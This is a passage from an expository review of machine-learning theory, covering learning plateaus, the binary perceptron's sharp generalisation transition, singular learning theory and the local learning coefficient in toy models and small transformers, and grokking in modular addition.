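The value of k depends on the network as well as the task. Ben Arous and colleagues consider a neuron that computes a function g, which differs from the function f that produced the labels. The average loss then contains a given power of m only if f and g both have a component of that order. Suppose f has components of order two and four. If g has both, with matching signs, k is 2 and the search takes about d log d examples. If g lacks the second-order component, k is 4 and the search takes about d³ examples.

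A mismatch can also change where training ends. With some combinations of signs, the overlap rises to about 0.71 and stays there for a very long time, while with others it remains near zero throughout.

Barak and colleagues found no plateau when they trained very wide networks with the activation function z^k on large batches. The error on sparse parity fell steadily from the first steps, while ReLU networks of similar width still had plateaus. Their theorem for ReLU networks uses batches of about d^k examples, which are so large that the relevant bits emerge in a single step. This still requires an enormous amount of data, but a plot of error against training steps would show no search phase.

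Reusing examples can also remove the barrier. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) proves that gradient descent can escape the limits set by the information exponent and the leap if it uses each batch just twice. This works for a much broader class of targets than staircases, though certain symmetric targets remain slow to learn. Training on repeated batches can also beat a single pass over more examples.

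A short calculation suggests why a second pass matters. The first step on an example changes a neuron's weights in proportion to the label times the input. On the second pass, the neuron's response to that example already depends on the label, so the new gradient involves y² and y³ as well as y. Suppose y = z³ − 3z, where z = v·x. The average of z·y is zero, which is why one pass is so slow, but the average of z·y³ is 324. The y³ term therefore provides a direct signal about v that y alone does not.

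Changing the loss can have a similar effect. When the network's output is near zero, the gradient of the squared error is proportional to the label, while the gradient of the absolute error depends only on the label's sign. For the same f, the average of z times the sign of y is about −0.44, so a two-layer network trained on the absolute error would get a usable signal from the start.

These tricks don't work for parity, because every power of a label that is +1 or −1 is either 1 or the label itself. With a fixed level of noise in the gradient, the number of computing steps that gradient descent needs to learn parity grows at least as fast as d to a power proportional to k, whatever the architecture. Yet if every label is correct, solving a system of linear equations finds the relevant bits from roughly d examples in about d³ operations. Barak and colleagues showed that their networks were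 not using this method, since they still learned the task when 49 per cent of the labels were flipped at random. The length of a plateau thus depends on both the task and the training method.

### What the calculation requires

Predicting a plateau's length requires knowing the target function, which determines k or the leap, and having an input distribution simple enough to average over. The results above assume that inputs are independent Gaussian numbers or independent fair bits. For text, nobody has a formula for the next word as a function of the words before it, and words are far from independent. Simon and colleagues write that real data distributions "have defied simple characterization", and that no unified framework yet connects the solvable nonlinear models. A language model may be passing through many plateaus at once without any of them showing in its total loss, if the separate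 drops add up to a smooth curve.

Theory is incomplete even for very small parities. In *Mathematical and sociological questions in LLM Theory, Deep Learning Theory*, Telgarsky lists the cases where theorists can show that a network learns from fewer examples than its linear approximation, which cannot learn new features. One case, shown by Margalit Glasgow in 2024, is a two-layer ReLU network learning a parity of two bits. According to Telgarsky, the result does not hold with standard initial weights, or with three or more bits. Telgarsky also lists as unknown whether practical networks, including transformers, learn from fewer examples than their linear approximations.

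## The binary perceptron: a sharp transition in the amount of data

We can ask how much any method could learn from a set of examples about the rule behind them, rather than how long a particular training method takes. Physicists answered this question around 1990 for the binary perceptron, one of the simplest networks, and found a true first-order transition in the amount of data.

### Teacher and student

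A perceptron is a single neuron that outputs the sign of w·x, where x is the input and w is its list of d weights. In the binary version, every weight is +1 or −1. One perceptron, the teacher, labels n random inputs. Another, the student, receives the inputs and labels but not the teacher's weights, and has to label new inputs correctly. Theorists like this set-up because they know the right answer and can average over all possible training sets.

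The control parameter is α = n/d, the number of examples per weight. The order parameter is the overlap R = w·w*/d, where w and w* are the student's and teacher's weights. A student with R = 1 is identical to the teacher, and one with R = 0 has half its weights right, as a random guess would.

The angle between the two lists of weights is arccos R. Student and teacher disagree only on inputs that fall between their two decision boundaries, so for large d the student mislabels a fraction arccos(R)/π of new inputs.

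### Counting the students that fit

Suppose the student is picked at random from all binary perceptrons that label the n examples correctly. Its likely overlap then depends on how many of those perceptrons have each value of R.

About e^(dH) perceptrons have overlap R, where H is the entropy −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p) at p = (1+R)/2, the share of weights that are right. Each one fits a single example with probability 1 − arccos(R)/π, and all n with that probability to the power n. The expected number that fit is therefore about e^(d·s(R)), with

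s(R) = H((1+R)/2) + α ln(1 − arccos(R)/π).

If s(R) is positive, the expected number grows exponentially with d. If it is negative, the number shrinks towards zero. Setting s(R) to zero gives the α at which students with each overlap disappear:

| Overlap R | New inputs mislabelled | Disappear at α |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 1.39 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 0.68 |

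As the training set grows, students that are almost right disappear before mediocre ones, because there are few of them and they make more mistakes than one would expect from so few wrong weights. A student with 0.5 per cent of its weights wrong mislabels 4.5 per cent of inputs. With d = 1,000, even a student with a single wrong weight mislabels about 2 per cent, so it would typically mislabel about 29 examples in a training set of 1,450.

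So the students that fit the data cannot approach the teacher gradually as data accumulate. At α = 1.4, apart from the teacher itself, which always fits, the only students that still fit have overlaps between roughly 0.5 and 0.8. At α ≈ 1.45 the last of these disappear, R jumps from about 0.7 to 1, and the error on new inputs drops from 25 per cent to zero.

The jump depends on the weights being discrete. A student with real-valued weights can come as close to the teacher as the data require. *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung, 1990) found that for smooth problems with continuous weights, the error eventually falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples.

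### Why the average is too high

The formula for s(R) uses the number of students that fit the data, averaged over all training sets. This gives an upper limit on the threshold, because if the average number of wrong students that fit is far below one, most training sets have none. *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (Baum and Lyuu, 1991) proves that, with binary inputs, the teacher is almost certainly the only fit at α = 2.0821. *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (Lyuu and Rivin) lowers the limit to 1.44797 and shows that the expected number of wrong students grows exponentially with d at or below that value.

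But the average can be large even when a typical training set leaves no wrong students. If one training set in a thousand leaves a million of them and the rest leave none, the average is a thousand and the typical number is zero. Something like this happens here, because similar students tend to survive or fail together. At α = 1.35 and d = 1,000, the formula gives an average of more than a trillion wrong students, while the more accurate theory predicts that a typical large training set leaves only the teacher.

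The typical number comes from averaging ln N, where N is the number of fitting students, instead of averaging N and then taking the logarithm. Physicists do this with the replica method, which starts from the identity

ln N = lim (Nᵏ − 1)/k as k → 0.

For a whole number k, Nᵏ counts the ways to choose k students that all fit, and its average can be calculated. The method then treats k as continuous and lets it shrink to zero, a step with no general justification. In 1990, Györgyi, and separately Sompolinsky and colleagues, used methods of this kind to find the transition to perfect generalisation. The threshold is close to 1.25.

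Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) proved in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* that the replica formula is correct for this and many related models. The formula reduces a problem with d unknown weights to optimizing a function of two numbers, one of which is the overlap. They evaluated it numerically and found a threshold of α ≈ 1.249.

This is a first-order transition in the strict sense. As d grows at fixed α, the overlap settles on a single value, and that value jumps at a threshold which follows from the model alone. The two states that exchange places are a large population of mediocre students and the single perfect one. In the language of free energy, the population wins below the threshold by sheer number. (For networks with continuous weights, a volume replaces the count.)

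Barbier and colleagues also study a rule with an even larger jump, the "symmetric door", which labels an input by whether |w·x|/√d exceeds a cut-off. If the cut-off makes both labels equally common, the best possible student does no better than chance up to α = 1 and is perfect beyond it. No two-label rule could be learned perfectly from fewer examples, since n labels carry at most n bits of information and the teacher has d unknown bits.

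All of this assumes that some student can match the teacher exactly. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, also studied rules that the student cannot reproduce. For those rules, the simple average generally gave learning curves of the wrong shape, and the fitting problem could have many separate, nearly equal minima with high barriers between them.

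### The hard region

The transition at 1.249 concerns what the examples determine, and the calculation does not account for how long learning takes. A learner with unlimited time could try all 2ᵈ students, but for d = 100 there are already about 10³⁰ of them.

Generalised approximate message passing (GAMP) is the best efficient method that Barbier and colleagues know of. It estimates each weight, along with the uncertainty of that estimate, and repeatedly updates both to fit the labels better. In the limit of large d, a fixed rule gives the overlap between the estimates and the teacher after each round. This rule leaves the overlap unchanged exactly where the replica function is flat, so the function used to locate the transition also describes the algorithm.

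GAMP's overlap with the teacher starts small and rises until it reaches a resting state. Below α = 1.249, that state is imperfect, but no method could do better. Between 1.249 and about 1.493, the best achievable overlap is perfect, but the imperfect state still exists and GAMP stops there. At 1.493, the imperfect state disappears in a bifurcation and GAMP reaches perfect overlap. For d = 1,000, about 1,250 examples are enough to identify the teacher, but GAMP needs nearly 1,500 to find it.

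The imperfect state in between is metastable, like the valley at m = 0 that traps a noiseless system after deeper valleys have appeared. Györgyi had already found that this state ends at 1.493, but had not connected that value to any algorithm. Methods that move randomly among well-fitting students may do worse than GAMP. Barbier and colleagues cite an earlier argument that other metastable states last until at least α ≈ 1.628, along with speculation from the same analysis that such methods would fail up to that point.

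Many theorists suspect that the region between 1.249 and 1.493 is hard for every efficient algorithm. *Disordered Systems Insights on Computational Hardness* (2022) reports that suitable message-passing methods reach the best possible performance everywhere except in the metastable region of a first-order transition, and describes the conjecture that no efficient method succeeds there. *Statistical physics of inference* (2015) also links hardness to first-order but not second-order transitions.

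Nobody has proved this for the perceptron. Sparse parity is a reason for caution, because solving linear equations beats gradient descent on that problem if every label is correct. It is also unclear how far the picture extends to real training. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, notes that most theory of such gaps concerns simple data, and asks how they would appear in deep learning.

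### Attention by position or by meaning

The same kind of calculation also works for networks that are richer and closer to modern ones than a single neuron with binary weights. *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) applies it to an attention layer, which can select the words to combine by their positions in the sentence or by their meanings.

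In the worked example, a sentence has two words, each a list of d random Gaussian numbers. The teacher mixes the two words using a fixed positional pattern, with weight ω, and a pattern that depends on the words, with weight 1 − ω. The student is one attention layer with d trainable weights. Its two order parameters are m, the overlap of its weights with the code that marks position, and θ, their overlap with the teacher's weights for meaning.

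Cui and colleagues derived equations for the minima of the training loss, including weight decay, when d and the number of examples n grow in proportion. They found two relevant minima. The positional minimum has m > 0 and θ = 0, so the student relies partly on position. The semantic minimum has m = 0 and θ > 0, so the student relies on meaning. For a sizeable range of ω, the positional minimum is lower when n/d is small, and the semantic minimum is lower once n/d passes a threshold. The more positional the teacher, the higher this threshold.

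For ω = 0.3, a simpler model that can use only position beats the attention layer when the amount of data is below the threshold. The attention layer overtakes it only after it switches to using meaning, and in some settings needs still more data.

The derivation assumes without proof that a message-passing algorithm converges, and Cui and colleagues cannot rule out a lower minimum that they failed to find. The larger gap is that gradient descent from random starting weights could reach either minimum or get stuck in another one. In their main experiments, with d = 1,000, it arrived at the predicted minimum, but it started either at the positional code or at the teacher's own weights.

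### Networks with many neurons

In networks with a hidden layer, the error can drop discontinuously even when the weights are continuous. Schwarze and Hertz (1993), in *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines*, studied networks whose hidden neurons vote on the answer. They found such a drop for both binary and continuous weights when the number of examples was proportional to the number of weights.

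*Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to networks with several layers, hidden layers about as wide as the input, and a broad choice of nonlinear functions. The teacher is a random network. The student has the same architecture and is given the distribution from which the teacher's weights were drawn. It averages over all possible networks, weighting each by how well it fits the data, and no method can have a lower average squared error. Since the number of weights grows as d², the control parameter is now α = n/d².

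With one hidden layer and little data, the best student approximates the teacher's output without reproducing any individual neuron. Beyond a threshold amount of data, its neurons begin to align with particular teacher neurons, which physicists call specialisation. If the nonlinear function is tanh, the error stays constant up to the threshold and then drops suddenly. A ReLU student can improve before specialising because it can learn a quadratic approximation of the teacher.

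Specialisation can happen in stages. Neurons that contribute more to the teacher's output can be learned from less data, so a teacher with two sizes of output weight produces two transitions. In networks with two hidden layers, the layer nearer the input can specialise first. For three or more layers, the theory covers only a restricted class of nonlinear functions, for which all layers specialise together.

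These are replica calculations, and most have not been proved. They may be wrong for a network that squares its inputs, where the numerical solution sometimes predicts specialisation that a rigorous result rules out. The two free energies differ by at most about one per cent, so Barbier and colleagues cannot tell whether the error is in the theory or in their numerical solution.

The theory covers only the end state, but it also helps explain plateaus. Barbier and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method, from random weights on teachers whose output weights took only a few values. The error fell quickly to the level of the unspecialised solution and stayed there, although the specialised solution was the preferred one. The time to escape grew exponentially with d. The equilibrium equations had predicted the error on the plateau and after it, but not how long the plateau would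 last. When the output weights varied continuously, the experiments did not settle whether specialisation was hard to reach.

### Many jumps in one smooth curve

If every neuron contributes a different amount, the transitions can become so numerous that the error curve looks smooth. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, give a condition for each hidden neuron, or feature, of a one-hidden-layer teacher. Feature i is learnable when

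(n/d) · vᵢ² / (Δ + ε)

exceeds a threshold set by the nonlinear function. Here vᵢ is the feature's output weight, Δ is the noise in the labels and ε is the remaining error of the best student. Features not yet learned act as extra noise, so each one the student learns lowers ε and makes the rest easier to learn. When a feature crosses the threshold, its overlap with the teacher jumps from zero to a positive value.

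Suppose the output weight of the i-th feature is proportional to 1/i. The number of learnable features grows as the square root of n, and the best possible error falls as 1/√n. Once the student has learned every feature, the error falls faster, as 1/n. A smooth power law in the total error can therefore consist of many separate first-order transitions, each too small to see.

The derivation is heuristic. It assumes, among other things, that each student feature overlaps appreciably with only one teacher feature, and it excludes nonlinear functions with a quadratic component, such as ReLU. The sampling experiments that agree with it started with the learnable features set to the teacher's values, so they check the equilibrium but not whether a learner could find it. Nguyen and Barbier also trained students with Adam, a common variant of SGD. Students with about as many hidden neurons as learnable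 features followed the same power laws with slightly higher error, while wider students overfitted. The extra error came from the weakest features and could be due to either a hard region or the training procedure.

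## The toy model of superposition

In networks with continuous weights, the volume of weights that fit the data replaces the count of students used for the perceptron. Singular learning theory describes how that volume behaves, and one of its most detailed tests used a network with only 18 weights.

### More features than dimensions

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that networks store more features (recognisable properties of the input) than they have neurons by giving the features directions that overlap slightly. They called this superposition and built a small network to study it.

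The network squeezes c numbers, one per feature, into a smaller number of hidden dimensions and then tries to restore the originals:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each feature has a vector in the hidden space (a column of W) and a bias (an entry of b). When one feature is on, any other feature whose vector points in a similar direction also receives some signal. A negative bias lets the ReLU set this interference to zero when it is weak.

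Elhage and colleagues gave the network five features of unequal importance and two hidden dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, with their vectors forming a pentagon. The network stored more features as they became sparser because interference raises the loss less when features rarely occur together.

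Chen, Lau and colleagues took this to the extreme in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. In their main version, exactly one of six equally important features is on in each input, with a random strength between 0 and 1. With two hidden dimensions, the network has twelve arrow coordinates and six biases. They proved that the gradient of the loss is zero when the arrows form certain regular polygons:

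- The square stores four features perfectly and loses two. Its loss is 0.111.
- The pentagon loses one feature, which accounts for 0.056 of its loss of 0.069. Most of the rest arises because the negative biases distort the outputs of the five stored features. A smaller part is interference: a feature at full strength causes a false output of about 0.14 in each neighbour.
- The hexagon stores all six features. Its loss of 0.048 is the lowest of the three, even though neighbouring arrows are closer together.

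The square and the pentagon also have variants. In one variant of the pentagon, the network always outputs 1/12 for the feature it has lost. This is the feature's average value, and outputting it lowers the loss by 0.007.

### Why volume matters

Many settings of the weights produce the same outputs. For example, rotating all six arrows together leaves the outputs unchanged. In the pentagon, the lost feature's bias can also take any negative value, and its arrow can be any sufficiently short vector. This gives the pentagon more freedom in weight space than the hexagon, which can only rotate. Statisticians call a model singular if different weights can give the same function, or if it has certain other defects.

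The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures this freedom. Take a point where the loss is at a local minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of that minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly as ε^λ. Some simple losses with two weights show how this works:

| Loss near the minimum | λ |
|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 |
| w₁² (w₂ has no effect) | 1/2 |
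| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | 1/2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1/4 |

If the loss rises as w² in one direction, the low-loss region has a width proportional to √ε in that direction, which adds ½ to λ. A separate direction in which the loss rises as w⁴ adds ¼, and a flat direction adds nothing. Multiplying the loss by 100 narrows the low-loss region but doesn't change λ. If ε falls by a factor of 100, the region's volume falls by a factor of 100 when λ = 1, but only by a factor of about 3 when λ = ¼.

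The hexagon has 18 weights and one free rotation, so 17 directions are fixed and λ is half that number, 8.5. The pentagon has three more free directions, so its λ is 7.

Now suppose a learner starts with a prior, a spread of plausible weights, and multiplies the probability of each setting by e^(−n × loss) after seeing n examples. The result is the Bayesian posterior. A setting whose loss is higher by δ loses a factor of e^(−nδ), so most of the probability in a region belongs to weights within about 1/n of its lowest loss L. Their volume is roughly n^(−λ), and the region's total probability is proportional to e^(−nL) n^(−λ). Minus the logarithm of this is the free energy:

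F ≈ nL + λ ln n.

Sumio Watanabe, the statistician who founded singular learning theory, proved a general version under technical conditions. This version also contains terms that grow more slowly than ln n or stay constant.

The region with the lowest free energy holds most of the probability. If one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another's but a λ 5 higher, it becomes the more probable of the two when n passes about 4,170, where 0.01n = 5 ln n. The odds shift from roughly 80 to 1 in favour of the simpler solution at 500 examples below that point to roughly 80 to 1 in favour of the more accurate one at 500 above it.

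For a fixed network, this change is steep but smooth. It becomes narrower relative to n as the difference in λ grows, so a true jump requires a limit in which the network also becomes more complex.

### An exchange that matched the theory

The hexagon's loss is 0.02055 lower than the pentagon's, and its λ is 1.5 higher. The two leading terms predict the switch from pentagon to hexagon at about n = 445. Chen and colleagues added a constant for the prior, which favoured weights near zero. The hexagon has longer arrows and larger biases, so this constant raised the prediction to n = 601.

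They then drew weights from the posterior with a standard sampling method, using ten datasets at each n. They classified each sample mainly by counting the corners of its polygon. The hexagon replaced the pentagon as the dominant shape between 600 and 700 examples. Few other predictions about networks of any size include a number like this that wasn't fitted to the result.

The agreement depends on some details, though. The correction for the prior moved the prediction by a third, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the constant terms are not well understood. Their probability model also contains a factor of ½ that their loss formula omits. If the sampler used the model as printed, the predicted exchange would be near 1,300, so the agreement holds only if the sampler did not.

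### An exchange that training did not make

Chen and colleagues also trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples, enough for the posterior to favour the hexagon. In one experiment, they started 30 runs near a square, and fewer than ten made a jump. In another, they started 400 runs from samples of the posterior at n = 100.

The plateaus in these runs matched the losses of the known polygons and their variants, and each drop in loss came with a rise in the estimated λ. The networks moved between variants of the square, from the square to the pentagon, and from the pentagon to its variant with the constant output of 1/12. None moved from the pentagon to the hexagon. Chen and colleagues suggest that a high barrier may separate the two, or that the step is possible but very unlikely.

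The move to the pentagon's variant is a mismatch in the other direction. According to the values in the paper, the variant becomes more probable than the plain pentagon under the posterior at about 1,600 examples. SGD made the move at 1,000, where the odds against the variant are still about 30 to 1.

This is possible because n stays fixed during training. More steps lower the loss on the same 1,000 examples but don't change how much a difference in loss counts against a difference in λ, as adding examples would. SGD also follows the gradient of the loss alone, without the λ ln n term. It can therefore move to a state with lower loss but lower posterior probability because of its extra complexity, and it can miss a better state that lies behind a barrier.

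Chen and colleagues propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. For every jump during training, there should be some n at which the posterior switches between the same two states. If we ignore the constant terms, this only requires λ to rise whenever the loss falls. The evidence was inconclusive for two of the observed jumps between variants of the square, because their predicted switches came at such small n that the constants and the errors in λ could determine the outcome. The analysis supported the hypothesis for the other jumps. Even if the hypothesis is true, it doesn't predict when a jump will happen during training.

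### Estimating the coefficient

Counting free directions works for polygons, but nobody can do it for a large network. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced a way to estimate λ from the trained weights w*:

1. Start a copy of the network at w*.
2. Move it by small steps that combine the gradient on a random batch, added random noise and a weak pull back towards w*.
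3. Average the loss along the way, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by n/ln n.

The noise is set so that each quadratic direction raises the average loss by (ln n)/(2n). A quartic direction adds half as much, and a flat one adds nothing. Multiplying these increases by n/ln n gives the directions' contributions to λ: ½, ¼ and 0.

The result depends on the sampler's settings. The estimate can diverge if the gradient steps are too large, and the copy explores too little before the run ends if they are too small. If the pull is too weak, the copy can escape to a region with lower loss. In the polygon experiments, some estimates for the squares with the most freedom were negative, although the true λ cannot be negative. The estimates still put the states in the right order, and different settings removed the negative values.

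*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) criticises the pull as ad hoc and the sampling as slow, and proposes a different measure of local volume that needs only a few samples. Supporters of the LLC can point to tests on networks whose true LLC is known. Lau and colleagues report accurate estimates for deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights. Lakkapragada (2025) tested smaller linear networks with a bottleneck of varying width in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*. The estimates followed the predicted curve but were roughly an eighth too low.

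Lakkapragada also fitted polynomials to inputs from a short interval and again got estimates below the theoretical value. Lakkapragada's explanation is that different coefficients can give the same function on the interval. This can't be exactly right, because two polynomials that agree on an interval have the same coefficients. But high powers of a number below 1 are tiny, so their coefficients hardly affect the loss. The definition of λ takes the tolerance to zero, but the estimator works at a finite tolerance and probably treats these coefficients as free.

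### Stages in two small transformers

The polygon results were an early test for a broader research programme. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023) proposed to understand a trained network by studying the transitions that formed it, much as biologists study how an embryo develops. It conjectured that most of the abrupt changes researchers see during training are phase transitions in the sense of singular learning theory. The hope was that this research would help safety testers know when and where to look during training, and ideally let developers intervene before a dangerous ability forms.

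The agenda also listed ways it could fail. Most important structures might form gradually, or transitions might be too frequent to sort through. Each transition might involve most of the network, or understanding the separate transitions might not be enough to understand the finished model.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the LLC at many checkpoints of two small transformers. One was a language model with about 3 million weights. The other, with about 50,000 weights, received pairs of inputs and outputs from an unknown linear rule and had to predict the output for a new input. Hoogland and colleagues placed a stage boundary wherever the smoothed LLC curve briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the network during each stage.

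| Network | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | It learned to predict the next token (a word or part of one) from the current token alone |
| Language | 900–6,500 | It began to use position and learned common sequences of three or four tokens |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads increasingly looked at the previous token; the LLC fell |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, which find an earlier use of the current token and copy what followed |
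| Language | After 17,000 | No significant change found |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | It learned to guess the average answer, zero, without using the examples in its input |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | It learned to use those examples |
| Regression | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | It got worse on unusually large inputs; the LLC fell |
| Regression | After 320,000 | No significant change found |

Runs with other seeds had similar stages. For the regression network, simpler measures based on the curvature of the loss did not show the boundaries clearly. Researchers can also use the LLC without knowing beforehand which structure will form, although they still have to work out what a change in the curve means.

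The stages in which the LLC fell are a problem for the theory. The exchanges described above replace a simpler, less accurate state with a more complex, more accurate one, and linear networks also gain complexity as they move from saddle to saddle. But the regression network kept improving on typical inputs while its LLC fell. If its loss and λ both decreased, the leading terms favour the later state at every n, so the exchange that the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis requires does not occur.

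Hoogland and colleagues suggest a partial explanation for the regression network. Many weights in its normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, went to zero. The network's output then depended on only a few internal dimensions, which made many other weights irrelevant. They describe a full explanation as an open problem, and they did not show that changes in the LLC cause the changes in behaviour.

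### From the posterior to a training run

The main objection to the programme is that SGD does not sample from the Bayesian posterior. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* concedes that physics has no phase transitions for a single particle, the counterpart of a single training run, but argues that the same loss landscape shapes both the posterior and the path of SGD. In the polygon experiments, both processes spend time at the same polygons, which supports this argument for the states themselves. But the posterior reached the hexagon and SGD did not, so the experiments don't support it for the sequence of states.

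There is some evidence that SGD, like the posterior, favors simpler solutions. When Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with a higher learning rate, smaller batches or more momentum, its LLC was lower and its test accuracy higher, even though most runs ended with almost no training error. But a general tendency toward low λ is not enough to predict when a jump will happen.

A reviewer commenting on the agenda argued that ideal Bayesian inference requires too much computation, so the theory needs a version for SGD or another practical algorithm. The perceptron's hard region illustrates the concern, because the best known efficient method does not reach the best state there.

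Lakkapragada tried to extend the theory to predict when jumps happen, using a version of the escape law that Ersoy and Wiesner later tested in linear networks. The hypothesis was that the wait before a jump grows exponentially with the drop in free energy between the two states. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks to add numbers modulo 53, a standard type of task for studying grokking, and 168 of them grokked. Lakkapragada judged the slope of the fitted line consistent with the hypothesis, but the line explained little of the variation in waiting times. In 60 runs of the toy model of superposition, even the sign of the slope depended on how the jumps were detected, and Lakkapragada called the result inconclusive.

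The support from modular addition is weaker still. The formula as printed implies a slope of the opposite sign, and the analysis left out the 332 runs that had not grokked, which may have had the longest waits. More fundamentally, the free energy difference between the start and the end doesn't determine the height of the barrier between them. Lakkapragada lists estimating the barriers as future work.

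Most of this evidence is also retrospective. In the transformers, a stage boundary shows up only after the LLC curve has levelled off and started to change again. The exchange between the pentagon and the hexagon is a partial exception because theory predicts where it occurs, but that prediction is about the posterior.

The method can at least be used on larger models. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) lists applications of the LLC and related measures to language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to a 9-billion-weight reward model, which scores another model's answers. Computing time may limit how often researchers can take these measurements during a run. The estimates for the 3-million-weight language model took about 200 hours on one high-end processor. *Patterning* (2026) also treats the LLC as something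 to change deliberately, whereas most earlier work only measured it.

Frequent measurements of the LLC are not enough to forecast a transition, because each one describes only the network's current weights, while the free-energy formula also requires the loss and λ of the state that will replace them. Chen and colleagues could calculate both because they knew the polygons. Even for three-layer networks, mathematicians often have only upper bounds on λ. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives a new bound that matches the known values when the network has a single input.

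## Grokking in modular addition

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 = 37. This task is the standard test case for grokking because the network that learns it is small enough for researchers to work out its method from the trained weights. They still disagree about why the network takes so long to learn that method.

### The delay

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of a table of equations a ∘ b = c and tested them on the rest. The operation ∘ could be addition, subtraction or division modulo 97, or the composition of two permutations. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

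In the best-known run by Power and colleagues, the network was trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It fitted these examples almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half hardly improved before step 100,000 and approached 100 per cent only near step one million. They switched off weight decay for this run to emphasise how late the improvement can begin. In most other experiments they used weight decay, and networks then needed less than half as much data as with most other changes they tried.

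The delay grows steeply as the amount of training data shrinks. For permutations of five objects, when the network trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing one percentage point lengthened the median wait before it generalised by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, removing five points makes the wait five to eight times as long. The time to fit the training examples stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose together. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, the network never generalised in the time allowed, even with 95 per cent of the table.

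### How the finished network adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. It saw 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, all of them at every step, with weight decay. It generalised after roughly 10,000 steps. They then worked out from its weights and internal signals how it adds:

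1. It converts a and b into the angles 2πka/113 and 2πkb/113, for a few whole numbers k, and stores the sine and cosine of each angle.
2. It combines these with the addition formulas of trigonometry to get the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 if c is correct and smaller otherwise.
4. It adds up these cosines over the different values of k and picks the c with the highest total.

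With a single k, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. For k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, that wrong answer would score 1.4 in total and the correct one 5.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss. Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest of the output was mostly noise.

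They also used the five frequencies to look back over the run. One measure, the restricted loss, keeps only these frequencies in the output. Another, the excluded loss, removes them and tests what is left on the training pairs. Together with the ordinary losses, these measures divide the run into three stages:

| Steps | Stage | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | The network fitted the training pairs without using the five frequencies |
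| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | The trigonometric method grew and the weights shrank, while training and test loss stayed flat |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | Weight decay removed the memorised answers, and the test loss dropped |

During circuit formation the excluded loss rose, which means that the network relied less on memorisation even for the training pairs. The general method was therefore largely in place before test accuracy jumped. Test accuracy probably stayed low until then because the memorising part still produced confident wrong answers for new pairs, which outweighed the general method's output.

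Barez and colleagues describe grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated measures like these most completely. Yet neither could have served as a warning during the run, because Nanda and colleagues learned which frequencies mattered from the finished network. Measuring how concentrated the weights are on a few frequencies, whichever they are, requires less advance knowledge, but this concentration rose sharply only during cleanup. Nanda and colleagues write that they lack a "general notion of criticality" that would let them predict when the jump will happen.

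### Why the general method wins

Once a network answers every training example correctly, it can still lower its loss by raising the score of each correct answer. This requires larger weights, but weight decay shrinks them. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that this conflict determines which circuit, or internal mechanism for producing answers, the network ends up using. A circuit is more efficient if it reaches the same scores with smaller weights. Training shifts weight from an inefficient circuit to an efficient one, even if both get every training example right.

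Grokking requires a generalising circuit that is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues simulated this with two ready-made lookup tables, one for generalising and one for memorising, whose strengths could grow during training. When both tables learned at the same speed, the delay before generalisation disappeared. When the generalising table was less efficient than the memorising one, the test loss never fell.

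Varma and colleagues' distinctive prediction is a critical dataset size below which memorising requires smaller weights than generalising. This is because memorising another example takes extra weight, whereas a general rule already covers it. In support of this, they found that as the dataset grew, networks trained on random labels, which can only be memorised, needed larger weights to produce the same scores, while networks that had generalised did not.

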